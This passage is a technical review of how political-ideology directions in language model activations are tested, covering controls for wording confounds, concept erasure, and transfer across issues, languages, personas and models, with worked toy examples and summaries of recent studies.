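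Holding out authors leaves their party's shared phrases in both the training and test sets. If topics are held out instead, the sets still share words that partisans use on every topic, such as the president's name. If the score falls on a new topic, the direction may depend on topic vocabulary, or stance may be harder to detect on that topic. The number of authors or topics also limits precision. Even a very large set of tweets from a few hundred authors provides only a few hundred independent tests of whether the direction works on new authors, so margins of error should come from resampling authors.

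Crossed sets also need grouping because leaving out one cell tilts the remaining word counts toward the wrong label. Suppose a researcher tests a word-count classifier on the eight minimum-wage cells by leaving out one cell at a time. When the missing cell combines "guarantee", "living wage" and "agree", two of the three remaining cells with "living wage" oppose a raise, as do two of the three with "agree". The classifier therefore wrongly labels the missing cell as opposed. The same happens for every cell, so accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all eight cells together and testing on other issues.

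### Comparing the direction with a wording direction

If the texts have wording labels, such as moderate or combative, a researcher can fit a second direction to those labels and compute its cosine with the political direction. A high cosine may mean that the political direction mostly tracks wording, or only that the two sets of labels are correlated in the data.

In the toy example, where h = s·a + w·b + noise for stance s and wording w, the difference in means is a + 0.8b for stance and 0.8a + b for wording. The cosine between them is 0.98, even though the model represents stance and wording along orthogonal directions. With balanced data, the cosine would be zero.

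A low cosine can mislead as well. Noël crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Directions from the same pair of phrasings, fitted to different halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points to token position as another cause of low cosines, because a model's computation before it writes an answer letter differs from its computation afterward. The political and wording directions should therefore come from the same prompts and the same token position.

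### Projecting out and erasing wording

Researchers can also try to remove wording and see what remains. If v is the political direction and û is the wording direction scaled to length 1, projecting out the wording gives

v′ = v − (v·û)û

The new direction is orthogonal to û. Projecting û out of the activations instead of out of v would give the same scores.

Linear concept erasure changes the activations themselves, so that no linear probe trained in the usual way can predict the wording from them. Its standard form, known as LEACE, simplifies for a two-valued label to

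r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of all activations. The vector δ contains the covariance between each number in the activation and the wording label. The fraction estimates an item's wording from its activation, and multiplying it by δ gives the amount to subtract. After the subtraction, the activations have exactly zero covariance with the wording label. Projecting out δ would also achieve this, but LEACE changes the activations as little as possible on average.

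The trouble comes when stance and wording are correlated. In the toy example δ is 0.8a + b, which contains a good deal of stance. In the plane of a and b, both methods leave only the component at right angles to δ, along a − 0.2b. An item's score on that component is

s − 0.8w + noise

For conservative items, w averages 0.8, so the average score is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A clean stance direction would give 1, so erasing wording has also removed 64% of the average stance signal. In general, if stance and wording have correlation ρ, erasure leaves 1 − ρ² of that signal, which is zero when they always agree. A probe's drop to chance after erasure therefore doesn't show that it used only wording.

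What remains after erasure still depends on wording. Conservative phrasing now lowers the score, so a probe on the erased activations classifies 95% of the disagreeing items correctly but only 57% of the agreeing ones. Its overall accuracy is 61%, compared with 84% for the clean direction.

There are two better options. For register, a researcher can estimate the wording direction from texts with no political stance, such as formal and casual cooking instructions. If register has the same direction in political texts, this estimate gives the wording direction b, and projecting it out leaves the stance direction a intact. Otherwise, regressing the activations on stance and wording together recovers a and b separately, provided that the stance and wording labels disagree on some items. If the two labels have a correlation of 0.8, it takes about 2.8 times as many items to match the precision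 of balanced data.

### Normalising within clusters

Another approach is to group similar prompts into clusters and subtract each cluster's average activation, sometimes rescaling what is left. If the clusters in the toy example match the wording exactly, their averages are w(0.8a + b), and subtracting them leaves

(s − 0.8w)·a + noise

Everything except the noise now lies along a, so the difference in means points in the right direction, even though the average stance signal has shrunk by the same 64%. But a clustering algorithm has no way to identify which differences come from wording. If it groups prompts by stance instead, the subtraction removes the stance signal.

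The evidence on cluster normalisation comes from a related problem, in which political leaning can interfere with the search for truth in a model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for truth in Llama 3.1 8B without using truth labels for the target task. One of their data sets, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the data. Some of their methods searched for directions that separate contradictory answers, and another trained a truth probe on simple number comparisons.

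When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except a group that combined many directions. Canavan and colleagues suggest that leaning is more prominent in the activations than truth. But the leaning labels may also correlate with names and vocabulary, so this doesn't settle what the model represents.

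The test of cluster normalisation used only maths problems whose prompts mentioned a professor's opinion about the answer. This cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, and normalising within clusters did not work appreciably better than subtracting overall averages. The result is discouraging, but it covers one model and one artificial cue, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a political direction.

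### Subtracting one issue from another

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, removed one political subject from another. They represented each subject by a matrix called a conceptor, which they computed from the activations of 100 pairs of opposing sentences:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the average product of an activation with itself, xxᵀ, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by C nearly preserves the directions in which the subject's activations are large and shrinks the others, with α setting how many survive. "Not C" is I − C, and two conceptors combine as

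A and B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If the abortion and LGBTQ-rights conceptors both multiply a direction by 0.9, the combined conceptor "abortion and not LGBTQ rights" multiplies it by about 0.10. If the abortion conceptor multiplies a direction by 0.9 and the LGBTQ-rights conceptor multiplies it by 0.1, the combined conceptor multiplies it by about 0.82.

They tested this in Gemma-2-2B-IT on 300 multiple-choice questions whose options concerned abortion, LGBTQ rights, both or neither. The subtraction raised the average probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. These figures are for each method's best settings, and the abortion conceptor alone raised the abortion-only option to 0.25, so the subtraction added little to that option.

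Each conceptor pools sentences from both sides of its issue, so the experiment mainly shows that researchers can separate issues. It doesn't separate liberal from conservative positions. Ideology, as a pattern across issues, would be in what the abortion and LGBTQ rights conceptors share, which the subtraction removes. The "and" combination keeps what they share, including any vocabulary and sentence structure common to the two sets of sentences.

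### Splitting a direction into parts

To remove wording from a direction, a researcher must first know what to remove. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a direction without naming them in advance. They matched each activation from one class with the most similar activation from the other, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on the differences. Tam's autoencoder was trained on the activations themselves, so it also had to represent what the two parties' tweets have in common. Subtracting matched activations cancels most of that shared content.

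Hiramatsu and colleagues then steered a model with each feature and had another language model describe the effect. A direction separating medical answers from general ones contained features for cell-signalling terms, clinical treatment and references to research. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was frequent use of the word "patients". A political direction could also contain features for single phrases.

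In most tests, the parts of the direction had more consistent effects than the whole. For medical text at the later Llama layer, descriptions of a part's effect on different prompts had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.14 for the whole direction. Language models did all the judging, and some of the improvement came from discarding unclear or overlapping features.

The way an autoencoder splits a direction into parts depends on the training sample, the number of features and the random starting point. Replacing the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, gave similar consistency but different parts. A researcher who split a political direction this way could identify wording to test for, but couldn't conclude that a fixed percentage of the direction is wording.

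### Which controls political studies have used

| Control | Political directions | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | Kim and colleagues, Nourji | Evaluation awareness, refusal |
| Random label for each group | No known use | Parts of speech, position in a model's reasoning |
| Word-count baseline on the same split | Not reported for Tam's tweets | Evaluation awareness, refusal |
| Untrained model | No known use | Linguistic properties |
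| Grouped split | By lawmaker in the name studies; not reported for Tam's tweets | Evaluation awareness |
| Comparison with a wording direction | Partly, through the register features in *The Neutral Mask* | Not in the studies above |
| Removing another concept | One issue from another, by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues | Refusal, from a direction for unsafe answers |
| Linear concept erasure of wording | No known use | Gender, parts of speech |
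| Cluster normalisation | No known use | A professor's opinion in maths problems |
| Splitting into learned features | Tam, using activations | Medical and unsafe text, using differences |

The most useful missing controls for Tam's direction are a split by legislator and a word-count baseline on that split. Both need only the public tweets with their account names and party labels. For the name-based directions, the most useful control to add from this list would be an untrained model.

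## Testing transfer across wordings, topics and languages

Most controls in the last section reuse the texts that produced the direction. In a transfer test, the researcher applies the direction, unchanged, to texts that differ from the originals in a known way. A direction that tracks ideology should still separate liberal from conservative items when the templates, the issues or even the language are new. Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they moved from lawmakers to news outlets, but with names instead of statements.

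### Freezing the direction and the threshold

Suppose a researcher has a crossed set of 20 issues and four templates. They fit the direction on 15 issues and three templates. Before looking at the remaining items, they fix the layer, the direction, which end counts as conservative, and the threshold between the two sides. They then score the items that have a new template, a new issue or both.

Deciding in advance which end of a direction is conservative matters because the direction can score below chance on new items. If the researcher counts any distance from an AUC of 0.5 as success, a direction that completely reverses liberal and conservative items looks like a good result.

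Fixing the threshold shows whether the zero point moves. Suppose conservative items average 1 and liberal items −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new template adds 3 to every score. Nearly all items now lie above the threshold of zero, so accuracy drops from 84% to 51%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the items hasn't changed. Reporting both figures is best, since accuracy alone would suggest the direction had lost the signal.

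The researcher can repeat this for every combination of one held-out template and one held-out group of five issues, which takes 16 fits. Each fit uses 9/16 of the items for training. Another 3/16 have only a new template, 3/16 have only a new issue, and 1/16 have both.

### Reading a train-by-test table

A small extension of the earlier toy model shows what the results can look like. Each item's activation now has three parts that depend on its side. The parts for general ideology and for the position on the particular issue each have length 1, and the part for wording has length 2. The three parts are at right angles to each other, the issue part is different for each issue, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

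The researcher trains on one issue, using templates in which the wording always matches the side. The difference in means is then the sum of all three parts. The table compares the accuracy of this combined direction with that of directions containing only one part each.

| Test items | Ideology only | Issue position only | Wording only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates, training issue | 84% | 84% | 98% | 99% |
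| Training templates, new issue | 84% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| New templates without the wording cue, training issue | 84% | 84% | 50% | 79% |
| New templates without the wording cue, new issue | 84% | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Templates that reverse the cue, training issue | 84% | 84% | 2% | 21% |
| Templates that reverse the cue, new issue | 84% | 50% | 2% | 11% |

If accuracy falls on new templates but not on new issues, the direction probably depends on wording. If it falls on new issues but not on new templates, the direction probably represents positions on the training issues rather than a pattern across issues. A score well below 50% means that the link between some cue and the political label has reversed between training and test. For example, "agree" may have been the liberal answer in training and the conservative one in the test.

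Most of the mixture's 98% accuracy on a new issue comes from wording, which the new issue shares with the old one. A test that changes only the issue can therefore make a wording direction look like a general ideological one. The mixture also contains an ideology part, but the reversed wording outweighs it, so a score of 11% doesn't rule out ideology.

A new issue can also reverse a cue, as abortion restrictions would for a direction that represents support for government action.

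To check whether stance is harder to detect on the new issue, the researcher can fit a separate direction to that issue alone. If the separate direction works on new items and the frozen one doesn't, stance on the issue is detectable, but along a different direction.

Training on more issues helps a direction transfer to new ones. In the toy model with balanced wording, a direction trained on one issue is 76% accurate on a new issue. With ten training issues, the issue-specific parts largely average out and accuracy rises to 83%, close to the 84% of the pure ideology direction. Results for each held-out issue are more informative than the average, because an average of 80% over five issues could mean 80% on each, or 100% on three and 50% (chance) on two.

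### Paraphrases by a single model

Researchers often create new wordings by asking a language model to rephrase their items. A direction that works on the paraphrases may still depend on wording, because the paraphrases may have kept the wording that matters. A model that uses words such as "burden" and "freedom" in conservative statements will probably use them again when it rephrases those statements. It may also change the grammar but keep the tone it uses for each side.

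If the word-count baseline, trained on the original items, also does well on the paraphrases, the two sets aren't different enough to rule out vocabulary as the explanation. It helps if people, or a model from another developer, write the test items using only a description of each position.

Some paraphrases change only the text around a statement, such as from "What is your opinion on" to "Give your verdict on". That text is the same for statements from both political sides, so changing it can show whether a direction depends on the prompt format, but not whether it depends on wording inside the statements.

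### Four political dimensions

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, tested political directions on text from new sources. They object to a single left–right scale because it can combine positions that don't belong together. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They therefore fitted separate directions for four dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz.

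For their training texts, they had GPT-4o comment from the left and from the right on 970 headlines from AllSides, a website about political bias in the news. This produced about 10,000 statements. They tried three methods on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: the difference in means, logistic regression, and the first principal component of the differences between paired left and right statements, which is the line along which those differences vary most. The table gives accuracies for Llama 3 8B on held-out statements by GPT-4o.

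| Dimension | Left and right ends | Difference in means | Principal component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality, market | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Diplomatic | Globe, nation | 98% | 83% | 99% |
| Civil | Liberty, authority | 87% | 79% | 92% |
| Society | Progress, tradition | 87% | 81% | 97% |

Across the eight models, average accuracy at the best-performing layer was 92% to 96% for logistic regression, 64% to 92% for the difference in means, and 50% to 84% for the principal component. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use only the best layer.

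Vocabulary could explain much of this success. The instructions given to GPT-4o contained different terms for each side, such as "progressive tax" and "wealth redistribution" for the economic left and "flat tax" and "deregulation" for the economic right. The test statements came from the same procedure. Each headline also has about ten statements, so if Hu and colleagues split the statements at random, most headlines appear in both the training and test data.

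Logistic regression did worst on the civil dimension in all eight models. One possible reason is that this dimension treats liberty as left-wing but includes gun policy, where American conservatives are usually the ones who appeal to liberty.

### What "disentangled" means

Hu and colleagues say that their method disentangles "concept confounds", meaning that directions for different dimensions become less similar. In Llama 3 8B, they report that the correlation between the directions for economic equality, which they count as left, and civil authority, which they count as right, fell from 0.85 at layer 8 to −0.17 by layer 28. It isn't certain which directions these numbers describe, because the accompanying figure in the version published at AAAI, an AI conference, has no direction for equality.

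A low correlation between dimensions doesn't show that stance is separate from wording. Statements about taxes and free speech use different words, so two directions that tracked only vocabulary could also be nearly at right angles. And if economic and civil positions lie along unrelated directions, neither direction alone represents ideology, meaning a pattern of positions across issues.

### New sources and new prompt formats

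The out-of-distribution test used statements based on two quizzes, 8values and AllSides' Rate Your Bias. Hu and colleagues compared their four specialised probes with a single probe trained on left and right statements without regard to dimension. They report that the specialised probes remained accurate on the new statements, while the single probe got worse. They chart the results by layer but give no table of accuracies.

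This test changed the source and the wording together. Some topics may have changed too, but Hu and colleagues did not hold out issues separately, so the result doesn't show how well the probes work on an unfamiliar issue.

The wording was also only partly new, because the terms in GPT-4o's instructions came from 8values and the headlines from AllSides, the same two sources as the test statements. One left-wing test item includes the sentence "Progressive wealth taxes and targeted redistribution can narrow the income gap", which closely matches two of the terms that GPT-4o received for the economic left.

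In one version of the comparison, each specialised probe received only statements from its own dimension. This gave it an advantage, because some words are left-wing in one dimension and right-wing in another. "Regulation", for example, is listed as both a left-wing economic term and a right-wing civil term. Two specialised probes can give the word opposite weights, but a single probe has to use one weight for both. The specialised probes could therefore do better without representing political positions more accurately.

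Another version tested every probe on statements from all four dimensions. This is closer to a test on new issues, since each specialised probe was trained on only one dimension. If the dimensions are equally large, a probe with 95% accuracy on its own dimension and 50% on the rest would score about 61% overall. A score well above that would suggest that the dimensions share something, although it could still be wording. A four-by-four table of each specialised probe's accuracy on each dimension would show which dimensions share it.

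Hu and colleagues also changed the text around the economic test statements. They added an instruction to guess the leaning, then the labels "equality" and "market", and finally the phrase "The leaning is" after the statement. The probe worked from the middle layers onward with each version, and the final phrase improved it most. The same phrase had followed the statements used to train their detection directions, so adding it restored the training format. The improvement is therefore evidence that the probe depends partly on format, though they suggest that the phrase gives the model useful context.

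### An English direction in other languages

Translation tests the effect of wording by changing nearly every word of a text. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) first gave seven models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. They paraphrased the instruction before each statement in 11 ways, but always used the official version of the statement in that language.

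The models' positions differed between languages. Of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 languages, 53 differed significantly on the social scale for the larger Aya Expanse model and 16 for the smallest Qwen model. English answers were usually strongly left-wing and libertarian, while Turkish and Slovenian answers were often closer to the centre or further right. Since the variation within each language came from the 11 instructions, these tests compare the effect of language with the effect of rewording an instruction. They don't measure the effect of rewording the statements, which could have been larger.

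Gurgurov and colleagues then fitted a direction for each attention head of Llama 3.1 8B, using the difference in means between 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. The best head had a probe accuracy of 90%. They added the directions for the 256 heads with the highest probe accuracy while the model answered the test in English, then did the same in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French without refitting. They report that the answers moved toward the intended side in every language.

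This is transfer from one language to others, but steering also made many answers unusable because the model refused or wrote something irrelevant. The table gives the average number of unusable answers per 62-statement test at the steering strength used for the main English result.

| Language | No steering | Toward conservative | Toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
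| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Unusable answers can shift a model's position on the Political Compass. The scoring formula adds up the weights of the answers, divides by a constant, and adds 0.38 on the economic scale and 2.41 on the social scale. If unusable answers count as zero, a model that answers nothing ends up slightly right of centre and on the authoritarian side. Some of the conservative shift in Romanian could therefore come from unusable answers. In Turkish, they would tend to hide a liberal shift. The clearest evidence of transfer comes from Slovenian, where nearly all the answers remained usable in both directions.

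The transfer makes it unlikely that the direction depends only on English spelling or set phrases, but it doesn't rule out vocabulary in a broader sense. A multilingual model may represent "tradition" and its Turkish translation in similar ways, so a direction for words that conservatives favour could work in both languages. A direction for angry tone could transfer too. A more direct test would be to apply the frozen English probe to labelled liberal and conservative texts in other languages, including texts in which each side uses the other's vocabulary.

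### Refitting in every language

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on the Political Compass Test in 33 languages from 50 countries and tried to reduce political bias in two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeek. The researchers computed directions in each language, aligned the activations with those for English, and averaged the results into one direction, rather than applying an unchanged English direction to other languages. They also steered less strongly when the model was less certain about its next word.

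The researchers used an orthogonal transformation to align a language with English, which rotates or reflects activations without changing lengths or angles. A rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length, so a good match between two political directions after alignment is weak evidence that the languages shared a direction beforehand. The match would be stronger evidence if the researchers learned the rotation from translated sentences about cooking or the weather and then tested it on political statements.

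The results before and after steering are surprisingly regular. These are five of the 32 languages in the published tables. Negative scores mean left-wing or libertarian positions, and positive scores mean right-wing or authoritarian ones.

| Language | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 | 33% |
| Hindi | −0.16 | −0.07 | 44% |
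| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 | 34% |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 | 34% |

Scores in all 32 languages kept their sign but shrank to between 31% and 44% of their original size. Portuguese therefore moved to the right and Zulu to the left, whereas adding one left–right direction everywhere should push every language the same way. The pattern looks more like answers becoming milder or less clear. Either change would bring scores closer to zero, because a classifier assigns each answer to one of four levels of agreement and multiplies its confidence, which is lower for vague answers, by 5 or 10. The researchers could also have chosen the sign of the steering separately for each language, but the formula in *Bias Beyond Borders* has a single direction and a single sign.

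The scores before steering may also partly reflect acquiescence, because they are based on how much the model agrees with each statement, and the paper doesn't describe reversing them where agreeing is the left-wing answer. The three highest scores are for Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga, which probably made up relatively little of the models' training text. If the scores were not reversed, they may be high in these languages just because the models answered "agree" more often.

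### Separating language from translation

Differences between languages are hard to interpret because translating a statement changes its wording as well as its language. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) examined this problem by giving the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. They studied the models' answers, not their activations.

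GPT-3.5 shifted the most, with its economic score rising from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French. Other models moved the opposite way or hardly moved, so French doesn't have the same political effect on every model. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and Spanish or French, though some of the models were very close together to begin with.

To test whether the official translations caused the shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements came out differently. Of the 13 shifts that had been robust in the original test, meaning that they didn't depend on a few particular statements, 12 kept their sign and stayed robust with the new translations. Language therefore seems to have an effect that doesn't come from one particular translation. But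 individual estimates could change considerably, as these examples from the economic scale show.

| Model and comparison | Official translations | DeepL translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French minus English | 4.78 | 5.63 |
| GPT-4o, French minus English | −0.94 | −1.92 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish minus English | −1.72 | −1.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish minus French | −0.31 | 1.06 |

Qwen is slightly further left in Spanish than in French with the official translations, but more than a point further right with the DeepL versions. A researcher with only one translation couldn't tell how much of either difference came from language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues caution that even this comparison can't show exactly how much of a shift comes from language and how much from translation, because the new translations also ran in separate sessions.

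The choice of questionnaire also matters. Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires and found very few differences among five Western European languages.

If a political direction derived from English texts does worse on Spanish translations of them, the cause could be the change of language or the translator's choice of words. Comparing two independent Spanish translations would show how much the score depends on the translator. Translating the Spanish back into English would test the effect of changed wording in the original language. If the direction does as badly on the back-translated English as on the Spanish, wording is the more likely cause.

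Such a test should also use issues that are absent from the training data. Hu and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues, and *Bias Beyond Borders* do not report a test that holds out templates and issues together, so their results can't be used to fill in the bottom rows of the train-by-test table.

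## Testing transfer across instructions and models

An instruction, unlike a translation, can change the viewpoint without changing the statement. The researcher puts one sentence in front of the statement, such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and scores the statement with the same direction. The statement's vocabulary, tone and format are identical under every instruction, so they can't explain a change in its score on their own.

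The expected score depends on what the direction tracks. The table shows the expected results for four kinds of direction when the instruction assigns the model a liberal or a conservative role, called a persona.

| What the direction tracks | Liberal statement, liberal persona | Liberal statement, conservative persona | Conservative statement, liberal persona | Conservative statement, conservative persona |
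|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of the statement | Liberal | Liberal | Conservative | Conservative |
| Wording of the statement | Liberal | Liberal | Conservative | Conservative |
| Viewpoint of the persona | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal | Conservative |
| Persona's agreement with the statement | High | Low | Low | High |

The first two rows are the same because each statement keeps its own wording, so a stable score is evidence for stance only if the statements come from a crossed set. If the score changes with the persona, the direction responds to more than the statement. Part of the change could still come from wording, because the instruction adds its own words, including "conservative".

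### How a persona rearranges words

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested how much a one-sentence instruction changes inside a model. They used four system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Two told the model to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican", one told it to respond as a helpful AI assistant, and one was empty. Both political prompts name a party along with an ideology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of party from the effect of ideology.

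They put common English words into five templates. Four were user messages, such as a request to define the word or list its associations, and the fifth included the start of the model's reply. For each word, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over the templates. The main results come from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B and cover 9,493 words.

Kozlowski and colleagues also built 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis is the difference between the activations of two opposite words, averaged over ten such pairs. A word's position on an axis is the cosine between its activation and the axis. They recomputed both the word activations and the axes under each system prompt.

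With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (r = 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were (r = 0.79). The assistant prompt produced a correlation of 0.21, so even a nonpolitical instruction had some effect.

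The angles between the axes changed in the same way. The cosine between the "liberal" axis and the "us" versus "them" axis was 0.52 under the liberal persona and −0.48 under the conservative one. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. These were the largest changes, and they concern approval of one's own side, which is closer to partisanship than to ideology.

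Some smaller changes look more ideological. "Collective" was associated with "strong" under the liberal persona (0.35) but hardly at all under the conservative one. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one. These are still associations between words rather than positions on policy.

The changed angles also predicted how the model responded to steering. Kozlowski and colleagues asked the model, for example, whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad" while they pushed the activation along a different axis, such as soft–hard. They measured the side effects on its answers, which they call spillovers, for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes, averaging over 1,000 words. The table gives the correlation between the spillovers and the cosines between axes.

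| Source of the cosines | Spillovers under the liberal persona | Spillovers under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Assistant prompt | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Even the opposite persona's cosines predicted the spillovers moderately well, because most relations between concepts don't depend on politics. But the differences between the two personas' cosines also predicted the differences between their spillovers, with a correlation of 0.69, so the same push can have a different effect after a different instruction.

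### Fixed probes under a changing persona

In the word experiment, the axes changed with the prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes for truth and morality without a system prompt and kept them fixed when the prompt changed. The data were uncontroversial and consisted of 9,192 true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles and 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick and lying about being sick. They used some items only for testing.

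They compared three kinds of probe. One used the whole activation, and another used eight features from a sparse autoencoder. The third used only the activations of chosen words such as "accurate" and "false", so that it would be less likely to learn accidental differences between the true and false statements.

On ordinary statements, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, except for the autoencoder probe for truth, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. The results were very different for 360 claims and 300 actions on subjects such as election integrity, climate change, abortion and gun ownership.

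With no persona, the whole-activation probe assigned a median 86% probability of being true to claims that liberals tend to endorse. The liberal persona raised this median to 98%, and the conservative persona lowered it to well below 50%. The medians for the other two probes also fell below 50% under the conservative persona. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of being acceptable ranged across the three probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative persona.

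This matches the last row of the first table, so the probes' scores depend on whether the persona would agree with the statement. The scores also track the model's answers. Even with a conservative persona, the model rarely denied climate change, and the truth probes still scored many conservative claims as untrue.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found an even simpler way to reverse a fixed truth direction. They told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, after which false answers to basic science questions scored as more factual than true ones. They suggest that the direction may have tracked the answer the model treats as correct, which is normally the true one.

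To rule this out, they refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training data. Its readings for general facts then stayed roughly stable in long conversations, but the readings still reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. In a scripted argument about that question, the readings swung back and forth as the model's assigned side changed.

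Training a direction on several instructions helps with those instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will be stable under others. Researchers would therefore need to test a political direction on instructions absent from its training data, including neutral ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth had a sizeable effect on the sentence's position along truth directions.

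Truth and morality probes can't show how a liberal–conservative probe would behave, and Kozlowski and colleagues did not test a fixed political direction across personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to that test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using a preference direction. They fitted it to a model's choices between pairs of tasks, with no persona, then applied it to political claims written as the model's own words under a Democratic and a Republican persona.

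In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap between the scores of Democratic and Republican claims changed sign with the persona. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap was large under the Democratic persona and close to zero under the Republican one. Qwen's result is again consistent with a direction that tracks agreement.

Gilg and colleagues also trained a baseline probe on a separate text encoder's embeddings of the same conversations. When the prompt gave no persona, this probe separated the two parties' claims about as well as the preference probe. Its scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. A general summary of the conversation's text can therefore be enough to produce a reversal under a new instruction, without any contribution from the model's own viewpoint.

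### Whether the direction or the statement moves

Let d₀ be a direction fitted without a persona and h₀ a statement's activation without one, and let d₁ and h₁ be the same with a persona. If the researcher refits the direction, the statement's score changes by

d₁·h₁ − d₀·h₀ = d₀·(h₁ − h₀) + (d₁ − d₀)·h₁

The first term comes from the change in the statement's activation and the second from the change in the direction. A fixed probe has only the first term, so the results for truth and morality show that the activations changed. Liberal and conservative claims shifted in opposite ways, while ordinary claims mostly stayed on the correct side, so the persona can't simply have added the same vector to every activation.

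The word experiment combines both terms, and an invented example shows how this can exaggerate the change. Suppose each word has a political association p and an evaluation e, which are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The model stores them along perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. A liberal persona then makes liberal words seem better by adding half of p to the evaluation:

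h = p·a + (e + 0.5p)·b

Politics and evaluation now correlate at 0.45 along the fixed directions a and b. If the researcher instead rebuilds the political axis from word pairs such as "liberal" and "conservative", the axis becomes a + 0.5b, but only because those words have moved and the difference between them now includes some evaluation. The correlation measured with the rebuilt axis is 0.75, the same as under the liberal persona in Llama.

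Kozlowski and colleagues could separate the two terms by applying the axes from the empty prompt to the words under each persona, and the axes from each persona to the words under the empty prompt. A political direction fitted to activations from a model with a partisan persona may also include approval of that side.

Other studies compared refitted directions, but not political ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without relevant context. In four models, the vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers. For political claims from PolitiFact, the angle widened again in the later layers of three models. But each vector came from a single statement, so the angle also includes changes unrelated to a general truth direction.

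A large angle between two probes doesn't prove that the model has switched to a new representation. Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe for each of seven personas and found that the probes were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of 0.09. Yet every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than expected from the similarity between the two personas' preferences alone.

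### Three ways to compare models

A direction from one model usually can't be copied into another. The activations may have different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one model has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other. A direction can be copied between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B because the Instruct version was trained from the base. For unrelated models, "transfer" can mean refitting the direction in the second model, comparing how directions relate to each other within each model, or learning a map between the two activation spaces.

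Most political studies that cover several models fit a separate direction in each one, as Nadeem and colleagues did for DeepSeek and Mistral. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found left, centre and right texts roughly in that order along the main line of variation in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. This shows that the method works in each model, but the models could still rank individual texts differently. A better test would correlate the two models' scores for the same texts, separately among left texts and among right texts.

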